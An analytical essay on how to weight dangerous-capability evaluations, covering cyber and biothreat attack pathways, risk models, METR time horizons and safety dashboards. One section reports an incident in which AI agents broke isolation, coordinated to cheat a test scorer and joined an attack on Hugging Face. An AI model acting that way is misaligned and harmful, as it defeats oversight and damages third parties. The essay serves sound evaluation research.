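| Step | Thief alone | With Model X | With Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the building | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Get in | 80% | 100% | 80% |
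| Defeat the alarm | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Get out | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Sell the painting | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Average of the five steps | 69% | 81% | 78% |
| Chance of completing all five | 2.6% | 5% | 26% |

If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the theft is the product of the five figures. Model X makes the thief perfect at four steps and has the better average, but it only doubles the chance of success, while Model Y raises it tenfold by helping only with the alarm. Help with the other four steps cannot raise the chance above 5%, because the alarm still stops 19 attempts in 20.

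Raising a step's success rate from p to 100% multiplies the overall chance of success by 1/p. A model could therefore raise that chance by at most a factor of 20 at the alarm, 1.25 at the entrance and 1.11 at the sale. A suite with ten questions on each step would weight the steps equally.

These factors are upper limits on the gain, so an evaluation team also has to judge how much of it AI could deliver. If the barrier were a steel door, a language model's advice might make little difference. Bottlenecks also change as models improve. Once a model can reliably defeat the alarm, getting in and getting out become the hardest steps, and the evaluation team should shift its effort towards them.

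A low success rate doesn't always make a step a bottleneck. If the thief could practise on the alarm 20 times without being caught, a 5% chance per attempt would become a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The consequences of each failure therefore matter, and so does who the thief is, since an alarm engineer might find this step the easiest of the five. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) objects that evaluations often leave the assumed attacker unstated, and proposes that testers specify six attributes in advance: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

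### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

In March 2025, Google DeepMind applied this approach to cyber offence. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts, from more than 20 countries, to use AI in cyberattacks. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued the attempts. Attackers had, for example, asked AI to research published software flaws or to make fraudulent emails more convincing.

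The team also used investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and a public list of major cyber incidents. It chose attack types by how common they were, how much harm they did and how much AI might help. Seven made the final set:

- phishing, which tricks people with deceptive messages
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a website or network with traffic
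- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws the software's makers don't know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that others visit

Rodriguez and colleagues compare this set with the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. They weight each attack technique by how often investigators have observed it, much as a price index weights each good by how much households spend on it. They aim to produce a "cost differential score" that shows how much cheaper a model makes attacks.

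Weighting domains by prevalence suits questions about typical attacks. Suppose phishing makes up 60% of attacks and zero-day attacks 2%, and a model cuts the cost of phishing by half and of zero-day attacks by 90%. Phishing lowers the prevalence-weighted cost index by 30 points, and zero-day attacks lower it by 1.8. The drop in the cost of zero-day attacks might still be the more alarming change, because only well-resourced groups could afford them before. However, the published test results are simple success rates, so prevalence weights do not affect them.

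#### What each phase of an attack costs

To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues combined Mandiant's records with a survey of ten security experts at Google. The survey covered 13 exceptionally high-impact attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the WannaCry ransomware. Each expert considered two attacks and estimated the working days and money that a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. A second expert checked or commented on each case. The team valued working time at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

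| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (building the malicious software) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (such as theft or sabotage) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to run the software) | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery (getting the software to the target) | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control (directing it from outside) | 3 | 6% |
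| Installation (securing a lasting foothold) | 2 | 3% |

On these figures, a model that halved the cost of weaponization would cut the cost of the average attack by 18%, while one that eliminated the cost of installation would cut it by only 3%. Cost is a better measure of a bottleneck than success rate alone, because repeated failures use up time and money.

Thirteen attacks are a small sample, though. The actions-on-objectives phase cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage attack of 2020. Weighting the phases by average cost would give this one about 63% of the weight with SolarWinds and 5% without it, if the other averages stayed the same. Percentage shares are steadier because no single expensive attack can dominate them. Both kinds of figure describe a skilled professional, and a beginner might spend most of the effort on phases that a Google specialist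 finds easy.

#### The 50 challenges

The team then selected 50 challenges that tested the bottleneck skills. They came from the private library of a security company, Pattern Labs, so a model was unlikely to have seen them in training. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash was allowed 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: both of the trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones.

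Rodriguez and colleagues also report a success rate for each skill. If every challenge belongs to exactly one skill, only one set of task counts fits those rates and the total of 11.

| Skill | Implied number of challenges | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and blame) | 15 | 40% |
| Malware development | 10 | 30% |
| Information gathering | 9 | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 16 | 6% |

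Operational security would then make up 30% of the challenges. Rodriguez and colleagues say the model's strength there would mainly help attackers in the installation and command-and-control phases, which together accounted for about 10% of an attack's cost in their survey. They argue that the field neglects evasion and persistence, where AI shows promise for attackers. But a high score in phases that account for so little of the cost lowers the total much less than the same score in weaponization would. Their argument is stronger for inexperienced attackers, who may be caught because they can't hide well.

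Gemini 2.0 Flash's score is now out of date. The model often mistyped commands or repeated small variations of a failed approach, and Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mostly made attackers faster without giving them breakthrough abilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on Cybench, another set of hacking challenges, rose within 2025 from about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 60% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. By 2026, OpenAI's models had solved AISI's Zero Energy range and reached the "Critical" level for cyber. These tests differ too much from the 50 challenges for a direct comparison, but the 2025 conclusion about what AI could do no longer holds.

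The cost survey also needs to be repeated because it covered attacks carried out without AI. If models have made weaponization easy, it may no longer be the main bottleneck, and a suite that concentrates on it will produce high scores without measuring what still limits attackers.

### A biological suite built from a pathway

There are far fewer biological attacks to count, so a biology team has to build the pathway largely from expert knowledge. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) did this for bacterial weapons in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*. Ten biosecurity experts helped divide the whole process, including decisions and secrecy as well as laboratory work, into nine categories, which break down into 27 elements and then 117 tasks. Only vetted users can see the full task list.

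Seven experts and eight non-experts then wrote questions that an attacker might ask during each task. Non-experts took part because an attacker without training would ask different questions from a microbiologist. The two groups wrote 2,991 questions, of which 1,361 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, easily answered questions and those about terrorism in general.

The hierarchy shows where a model's correct answers fall, which an overall score does not. Ackerman and colleagues explain that a model scoring 25% on a question set could still be dangerous if its correct answers amount to fairly complete instructions for one task.

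The nine categories have no assigned weights. The smallest has 5 tasks and 30 queries, and the largest has 24 tasks and 279 queries, so the largest would count more than nine times as much in a score pooled across queries. The difference comes mostly from how many tasks the experts listed. The same thing happens when a job analyst sums ratings across tasks.

The team did weight its effort by task. The experts rated how much AI might help with each task, and the team assigned at least five question writers to tasks with the highest rating and at least three to the rest. The experts also marked each task as essential or merely helpful. A bottleneck analysis needs both ratings, plus an estimate of how often attackers fail at each task.

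Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) turned this structure into a test in the second paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*. They collected more than 7,000 candidate items from online prompt writers, red teaming (in which people play the attacker) and existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates, checked quality and kept only items that could reveal uplift, meaning a person could not easily answer them with an ordinary search. This left 1,010 items.

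Removing items that a search engine can answer makes sense for a test of uplift, but it also changes the implicit weights. Suppose two categories start with 100 items each, and a search engine can answer 80 in the first and 20 in the second. The filter leaves 20 items in the first and 80 in the second, so the second has four times as many. The second may deserve more attention because a model adds more there, but attackers might be held back by a lack of equipment or practical skill rather than a lack of hard-to-find information.

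#### What the pilot measured

The third paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), reports a trial of the suite on an unnamed open model. Fifteen specialists rated 942 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, hazard to the public and how likely a user would be to accept them. The team combined these ratings into a risk score for each answer and adjusted it for how often the model refused. The formula weights the qualities of an answer but not its category or whether the task is essential. The headline result is the share of all answers that score above a threshold, so categories with more items count for more.

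The printed formula appears to contain an error. It multiplies five times the hazard rating by half the product of accuracy and completeness, so the score could reach 2,500 before other adjustments. But the thresholds are 55 and 70, and the reported average is 33. The team probably added the two parts, since that gives a scale from 0 to 100 and a score of about 34 for average ratings. This matters because addition makes the score compensatory, so a high hazard rating from specialists can partly offset low accuracy.

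About 10% of answers exceeded the lower threshold and 1.6% the higher one. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low biosecurity risk and that its performance did not differ drastically across categories. The share of answers above the lower threshold ranged from 3.4% to 19.4% across the nine categories, yet all nine received an A. Those percentages are consistent with 1 answer out of 29 and 12 out of 62, counts too small to show reliably whether the categories differ.

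Another measure counts answers that are either hazardous or both accurate and complete. At the lower threshold, the paper reports 47.6% overall but at least 75.9% in every category. An overall rate can't be lower than the rate in every category, so one set of figures must be wrong or use a different definition.

Even a correct overall percentage would be weak evidence about a pathway. The most dangerous 10% of answers may remove an attacker's only real obstacle if they all concern the hardest step, but may leave the attacker stuck there if they are spread thinly across all nine categories. Evaluators can use the suite's structure to tell these cases apart, but only with additional evidence about which steps stop attackers.

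### From test scores to expected harm

A team can use a pathway to choose tasks and, with enough estimates, to calculate how much harm a better test score would add. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), SaferAI wrote that such calculations were needed because no cyber benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats such as ransomware attacks. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published models of nine attack scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states, using a method described in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

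In each scenario,

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is the chance of completing every necessary step. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data. Murray and colleagues first estimate each factor assuming AI gives attackers little or no help. Experts then estimate how the factors would change if AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty on Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

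A hypothetical example shows why all four factors matter. If 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises every factor by half, the expected damage is multiplied by 1.5⁴, to about $101 million. A test that measured only the chance of success would show a 50% increase, even though expected damage had grown about fivefold.

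Such a model also produces weights for tests. Suppose 10 more points on an exploitation test would raise the success rate of the exploitation step from 20% to 30%, while 10 more points on a data-theft test would raise the success rate of the data-theft step from 80% to 90%. The first change adds 50% to the expected damage and the second adds 12.5%, so a point on the exploitation test should count four times as much. This ratio would change as the AI model improved, which fixed weights cannot reflect.

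Murray and colleagues found that the best AI systems at the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and that AI able to solve every benchmark task would raise it significantly further. AI did not consistently favour weak or strong attackers, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase. That last result is a reason to test for more than technical success, because AI might also attract more attackers or let each one attack more often.

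The numbers are much less certain than the structure, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Nine specialists made estimates for one scenario. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the team had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the results. The models' estimates broadly matched people's on probabilities but differed more on quantities such as the number of attackers. Their estimates of total risk were also lower and were given with more confidence.

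Errors compound when a risk model multiplies the probabilities of many steps. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 35% of the time. At 80% per step, it succeeds about 11% of the time. An expert could easily confuse 80% with 90%, and repeating that mistake across all ten estimates changes the expected damage by a factor of about three.

The benchmarks do not cover every step either. Murray and colleagues had no suitable test of social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), so they estimated its effects from hacking benchmarks. Phishing attacks depend heavily on social engineering. Because of this gap, adding a social-engineering test could reduce uncertainty more than adding another set of hacking challenges.

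Murray and colleagues measure all harm in economic terms and leave out deaths for simplicity, so their results cannot be used to weight cyber against biology. Within cyber, however, their approach is the best of those described here, because it connects a test score to an amount of harm and lets critics see which assumption they should dispute.

### What a record of attacks leaves out

Attack records are useful because they can correct experts' assumptions about how attackers use AI. A panel of specialists might concentrate on new exploits while real attackers use AI to polish their emails. But how often something appears in the records is a poor measure of the weight it deserves.

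Attack records reflect what models could do at the time of the attack. If an early model could not write a working exploit, attackers probably stopped asking and wrote their own, so exploit writing would look rare in the records. When a later model can write one, an evaluation suite based on the old records will give exploit writing the least weight just as it becomes dangerous. Zhang makes a similar point about ATT&CK and other attack catalogues, which people compile from behaviour they have already observed.

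Rare catastrophes are missing for a different reason, which is that the records are too short to include them. Suppose a common attack happens 1,000 times a year and costs $100,000 each time, while a disastrous one happens once a century and costs $100 billion. The expected losses are $100 million and $1 billion a year, so the disastrous attack should get 91% of the weight. A ten-year record would most likely contain 10,000 examples of the common attack and none of the disastrous one. An empty record also doesn't prove that an attack is very rare. If an attack hasn't happened in 50 years, an annual probability of almost 6% is still consistent with the record at the usual 95% confidence level.

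Attack records also include only the uses that someone detected. One of Rodriguez and colleagues' main sources covers known hacking groups' use of Google's own Gemini, so it doesn't capture the use of open models on private computers. Suppose investigators record 100 uses of AI for phishing and 20 for hiding from security software. If they detect half of the phishing uses but only 5% of the others, the true numbers are 200 and 400, and phishing's share is 33% rather than 83%. People who use AI to avoid detection are presumably harder to detect, so the records probably understate their share.

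Rodriguez and colleagues reduced some of these problems by also considering severity and AI's potential, and by surveying experts about high-impact attacks. Murray and colleagues used similar criteria, but they too favoured scenarios that had been common in the past, and their list of attack methods began with Rodriguez and colleagues' seven types. So if both teams give ransomware a prominent place, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

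Attack records are best used to set a minimum for what a suite covers. If attackers are already using AI for something, the suite should probably test it. An ability's absence from the record doesn't justify giving it a weight of zero.

### Coordination in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised joint projects to cheat the automatic scorer. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The trouble often began with agents whose tasks were unintentionally impossible.

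METR found that by working together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the group. The investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, but a small part of the activity was missing from their data, and they had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the rest. The finding that agents coordinated on a large scale does not depend on exact counts.

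Coordination between agents was not one of the three categories that OpenAI's framework tracked. The EU's Code of Practice does not name it separately, although its "loss of control" category is broad enough to include agents that organise themselves. A developer could therefore follow either document closely without reporting a result on coordination. OpenAI or others may still have tested for it privately or under another heading.

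*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction published in September, found that agents contacted others much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate. The paper suggests this may be "crude evidence" that training agents to work together could also increase unwanted coordination.

In November, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated a situation in which half the agents could not finish their task. Listing a shared message board in the agents' configuration was enough for some to start coordinating on it, which no rule forbade. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no keys were shared. An evaluation suite would therefore need to measure both whether agents coordinate and what their coordination achieves.

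The incident is strong evidence that a suite should test coordination, but poor evidence of how much weight coordination should have. Coordination's share of attack records depends on what an analyst counts, and it doesn't measure danger. If the analyst added the incident to Google's 12,000 records as one record, coordination would make up 0.008% of the total. Counting the 700 agents that joined the attack would give 5.5%, and counting the 70,000 messages and files would give 85%.

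Pathway analysis is more informative, because coordination between agents can remove bottlenecks in many kinds of attack. Suppose an attack has three steps and an agent has a 10% chance of completing each. One agent has a 0.1% chance of completing all three, and 50 agents working separately have about a 5% chance that at least one will finish. If the agents can share every success, only one of the 50 has to complete each step, and the group's chance rises to about 98%. Shared weaknesses and results that are hard to pass on would make the real gain smaller, but a suite that tests agents one at a time could still miss most of it.

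That makes coordination more useful as a test condition than as a separate domain with its own percentage. A team could run the same cyber tasks twice, first with isolated agents and then with agents that can exchange messages, keeping the number of agents and the computing budget the same. The difference would measure how much coordination adds to cyber capability. The team could then compare the higher result with its cyber threshold.

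## What changes when published scores are reweighted

Attack records and threat pathways can suggest what to test, but they rarely produce exact weights. Several published scores use exact weights, and recalculating those scores with different weights shows how much the results depend on the choice. Because most of these scores measure general ability or refusal of harmful requests, they provide little evidence about how much weight biology or cyber deserves.

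### Family weights and task choice in METR's time horizon

METR estimates a model's time horizon from about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, with between one and 20 tasks in each family. If every task counted equally, a family of 16 would count 16 times as much as a task with no relatives, although its tasks test much the same thing. METR therefore gives each task a weight of

1 / √(number of tasks in its family).

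Each task in a family of 16 gets a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts four times as much as a family with only one task.

Square-root weighting is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally and weighting all families equally. It gives a family of 16 tasks a total weight of 4, which matches the earlier formula for the effective number of tasks if results within the family have a correlation of 0.2. A family of four gets a total weight of 2, which matches the formula if the correlation is 0.33. If results within families are more correlated than this, large families still count for too much.

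In March 2026 METR published a re-analysis of its time horizons. It had just fixed an error in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and a staff member wanted to know which other choices mattered. The table shows how some of these choices affect recent models' 50% horizons.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Remove the family weights | Under 10% |
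| Drop the 66 shortest tasks | Under 10% |
| Cap every task's length at 8 hours | Falls 10–15% |
| Fit a different but reasonable curve | Falls by up to 35% |
| Correct for errors in the human task times | Falls by perhaps 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Leave out the public tasks | Usually changes 5–10%, but falls 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often halves or doubles |

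The family weights, the only weights METR sets explicitly, have little effect on its time horizon estimates. The choice of tasks has the largest effect, and removing the public tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Only 34 of the 228 tasks in the suite are public, and METR traces nearly all of the drop to five of them, the research engineering tasks in RE-Bench. On four of those five, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Public tasks can leak into training data, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR considers the scores legitimate. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks.

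If each RE-Bench task is its own family, as their names suggest, the five together carry roughly 4% of the total weight. They can still move the result by 40% because a task's influence on a fitted curve depends on its position as well as its weight. These tasks are long, and the suite has few other long tasks to show where the model starts to fail.

Better results can also lower the horizon estimated from the fitted curve. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve flatter, so it dropped to 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon rose as expected, nearly doubling to more than two hours.

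A team that tests for dangerous capabilities could copy the most useful of these checks with almost no extra work. It would remove one group of tasks at a time, recalculate the result and publish the largest change. If removing five tasks drops a model below a threshold, the team needs more tasks of that kind before it argues about weights.

### Horizons in other domains

METR's main suite covers software and research. Its 2025 paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks in other fields. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer were much shorter, about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. These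 figures describe the models of early 2025, and horizons for software have since grown many times over.

With gaps this large, a single horizon for all domains would depend almost entirely on the weights. Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use. The weighted geometric mean is 46 minutes if software gets 80% of the weight and about 4 minutes if it gets 20%.

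The measured speed of progress also depends on the weights. A software horizon that doubles every four months doubles three times a year, while Tesla's doubles 0.6 times. An equally weighted average of the two doubles 1.8 times a year, or once every 6.7 months. If software gets 90% of the weight, the average doubles every 4.3 months. Two analysts who chose different weights could therefore publish quite different forecasts from the same data.

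In some domains a horizon makes no sense. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so length barely predicted difficulty, and METR left video out of its main comparison. An index built from horizons would also have to leave video out, so the measurement method would set video's weight to zero. The comparison also has no horizon for biology or cyber offence, though METR listed tests of laboratory protocols and software vulnerabilities among the experiments it might run later.

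The estimates are rough because, for benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It warns that this assumption can cause large errors. The gap between software and computer use is probably too wide for such errors to explain, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

### Ten domains at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains from a leading theory of human intelligence and weights each at 10% to reward breadth. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. The score measures general ability rather than dangerous capabilities, but it is a useful test case for reweighting because the domain results are public and very uneven.

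The table shows GPT-5's results with an alternative set of weights. These weights come from the "property clusters" tradition of the philosopher of science Boyd, which Reynolds applied to AI.

| Domain | GPT-5's score | Equal weights | Reynolds's sample weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90% | 10% | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 100% | 10% | 12% |
| Mathematics | 100% | 10% | 13% |
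| Reasoning | 70% | 10% | 14% |
| Working memory | 40% | 10% | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 10% | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 10% | 7% |
| Visual processing | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| Auditory processing | 60% | 10% | 8% |
| Speed | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| **Weighted mean** | | **57%** | **64%** |

GPT-5 got zero for long-term memory storage because it could not retain new information from one session to the next. Under equal weights, this lowers its total by at most 10 points, so a model with the same defect could still score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that such a model would have a kind of amnesia. They call their weights one of many possible configurations and recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the total.

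The weights are equal only at the top level. Speech recognition makes up 4% of the whole score and planning only 1%, so someone who thinks planning matters more would have to change the weights inside the domains as well. GPT-5 scored 60% for auditory processing, entirely from recognising speech and producing a natural voice. It scored zero on rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart.

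A geometric mean penalizes the missing memory much more heavily, giving GPT-5 zero unless the analyst substitutes a small positive number, as Fourati did. The overall score then depends heavily on which number is chosen, even among values that no test can distinguish. With the domain scores in the table, replacing the zero with 1% gives 39%, 0.01% gives 24%, and 0.0001% gives 15%.

The geometric mean also exaggerates small improvements from zero. If GPT-5's memory storage rose to 30% and nothing else changed, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from 0% to 54%.

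Fourati's solution is to average the results over a range of formulas, from the arithmetic mean to the much stricter harmonic mean. This gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. Fourati supports these figures by noting that GPT-5 variants scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. This support is weak because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human ability are on different scales, and harder puzzles would have produced a different match. The average still depends on the substitute for zero and on which formulas the analyst includes.

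### Weights borrowed from human intelligence

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights treat a slow system and a forgetful one as equally deficient. A slow system can still learn, whereas one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. Reynolds would give more weight to the abilities that hold the others together:

weight of a domain = λ × (its link to general intelligence in people) + (1 − λ) × (how far other abilities depend on it).

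The first part comes from decades of human test data and the second from judgement. Reynolds varies λ between 0.6 and 0.9 and reports the resulting range of scores. A hypothetical model that is strong in reasoning and memory but weak in speed and hearing scores 68% with equal weights and 71% to 76% with Reynolds's weights.

Reynolds's main complaint concerns systems with no long-term memory storage, yet the sample weights give that domain 7%, less than the 10% it gets under equal weights. They also raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 64%. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative, and other researchers could defend different ones. But the example shows that someone can argue sensibly for unequal weights and still choose weights that don't seem to fit the argument.

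One problem is that nearly everyone in the human data can form new memories, whereas an AI model can lack this ability completely. An ability that hardly anyone lacks completely may explain little about the differences between people, even if losing it would be disastrous.

Reynolds suggests publishing both scores and treating a gap of more than 10 points as a sign of an uneven profile, and a gap of less than 5 as a sign that equal weights did little harm. GPT-5's gap is 7 points, although its domain scores range from 0% to 100%, because the two sets of weights are too similar to show how uneven its profile is. Giving half the weight to memory storage and splitting the rest equally would lower its score to 32%. Agreement between two weightings is reassuring only if they differ substantially and represent views people might hold.

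### Equal halves in a Chinese risk assessment

Some AI safety reports also publish composite scores, but Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) does not combine results across its seven risk areas, which include cyber offence, biology and chemistry, and self-replication. Each area has a green, a yellow and a red zone, and a model in the red zone of any area should not be developed or deployed further until someone reduces the risk. The researchers tested 18 models and, as of July 2025, had found none in a red zone, though most were in the yellow zone for persuasion.

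Within a risk area, however, they calculated a capability score:

capability score = ½ × (average of general benchmarks) + ½ × (average of benchmarks for that area).

The two halves of the score have equal weight, but the individual benchmarks within them do not. The results cover 11 general benchmarks, each worth about 4.5% of the score, and four cyber-offence benchmarks, each worth 12.5%. Within the general half, programming counts three times as much as knowledge because three benchmarks test programming and only one tests knowledge.

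Before averaging, the researchers rescaled every benchmark so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1. This makes the scores comparable, but it makes each model's result depend on the other models in the study. On HumanEval, a programming test, scores ran from 72.0 for a small Llama model to 98.2. Qwen-2.5-72b scored 84.2, which becomes 0.47. If the researchers had left out the small Llama, the lowest score would have been 78.7, and Qwen's 84.2 would have become 0.28.

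Rescaling also changes the value of a point. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, ranged over 80 points, so one point there is worth about a third as much as one on HumanEval.

Weighting the two halves equally also assumes that general ability is as informative about cyber risk as knowledge of cybersecurity. A model with 0.9 in general ability and 0.3 in cyber gets the same 0.6 as a model with 0.3 and 0.9. Counting general ability makes some sense, because a real attack needs reasoning and programming as well as specialist knowledge. But for the same reason, a model with 0.6 in each might be more dangerous than either of the others, and the formula gives it 0.6 too. Shanghai AI Lab reduces the effect of this problem by assigning its risk zones from separate experiments.

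### A dashboard with adjustable weights

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that covers the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. The team tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. A high score means the model behaved safely, for example by refusing a harmful request. The table lists the four developers with the best overall scores.

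| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 85.7 | 82.4 | 65.4 | 62.8 |
| Cyber offence | 73.3 | 67.9 | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Loss of control | 75.4 | 64.4 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Harmful manipulation | 59.8 | 55.4 | 41.4 | 48.1 |
| Overall | 73.5 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 59.3 |

The overall scores match a simple average of the four risks, so each has a weight of 25%. Anthropic has the highest score in every row, so it stays first under any positive weights. If the other three risks share the remaining weight equally, OpenAI loses second place to xAI only if cyber offence gets more than 78%. But xAI leads Z.ai by only 0.3 points, and the two swap places once manipulation gets more than about 28%.

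Manipulation also has the weakest measurements. The researchers reworded each item and placed it in a simulated workplace scenario, to stop models from relying on answers they had seen in training. A human reviewer judged that only 67% of the altered manipulation items still tested the same harm, compared with 92% for cyber offence. The order of xAI and Z.ai depends on a small change in the weight of the least reliable domain, so the two are better treated as tied.

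The scores describe the models in the study, which were not always a company's strongest. Anthropic's results, for example, come from Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Users can also switch between average and worst-case scores. The worst-case score takes the lowest result for each item across its different versions, then averages those results. Three models had almost the same average, but very different worst cases:

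| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |

Llama's good and bad answers must be spread across more items, so rewording a request often gets a harmful answer out of it. Someone who wants to misuse a model can reword a request as often as necessary, which is a strong argument for using the worst-case score. However, random variation also lowers that score. If a model answers safely 95% of the time and each item has five independent versions, it will answer all five safely only 77% of the time.

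The most unusual control on the website is a slider for how much a model's capability counts. The formula is

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w,

where s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a general capability index from the company Artificial Analysis, and w is the position of the slider, from 0 to 1. The idea is that a capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 50, while another has a safety score of 60 and a capability of 20.

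| Slider (w) | Safer, more capable model | Less safe, less capable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 71 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 69 |
| 1 | 50 | 80 |

The models' order reverses when w is about 0.38. Emmerson and colleagues let users choose w and do not claim that any setting is correct. But users have no evidence for picking 0.3 over 0.5, and this choice determines which model looks riskier.

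A geometric mean suits this score because low numbers are the worrying ones. The capability index is a weaker part of the formula. Each model has the same index value for all four risks, so the index cannot distinguish a model that is unusually good at biology from one that is unusually good at programming. Its scale is also arbitrary. If a new edition of the index moved the first model from 50 to 60, that model's score at w = 0.5 would fall from 63 to 57 even though the model had not changed.

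Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the website. Twenty said they understood what the scores meant, but only ten said they understood what the scores did not represent. These are self-reports from a small convenience sample, but they suggest that adjustable weights will not keep readers from overinterpreting a score unless the website also explains the score's limits.

### Whether named domains are statistically distinct

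Anyone who assigns a weight to "biology" or "honesty" assumes that the tests under that heading measure one thing and that tests under other headings measure something else. Two studies from 2026 checked this assumption for public benchmarks.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used a method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Their version is

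chance of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is its discrimination, which shows how sharply the question separates models just above that difficulty from models just below it.

One study ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models, then looked for the smallest number of underlying abilities that could explain the differences between 134 of them. One ability explained 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%. The study labeled these three abilities "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01), so a single "safety score" would combine two unrelated abilities.

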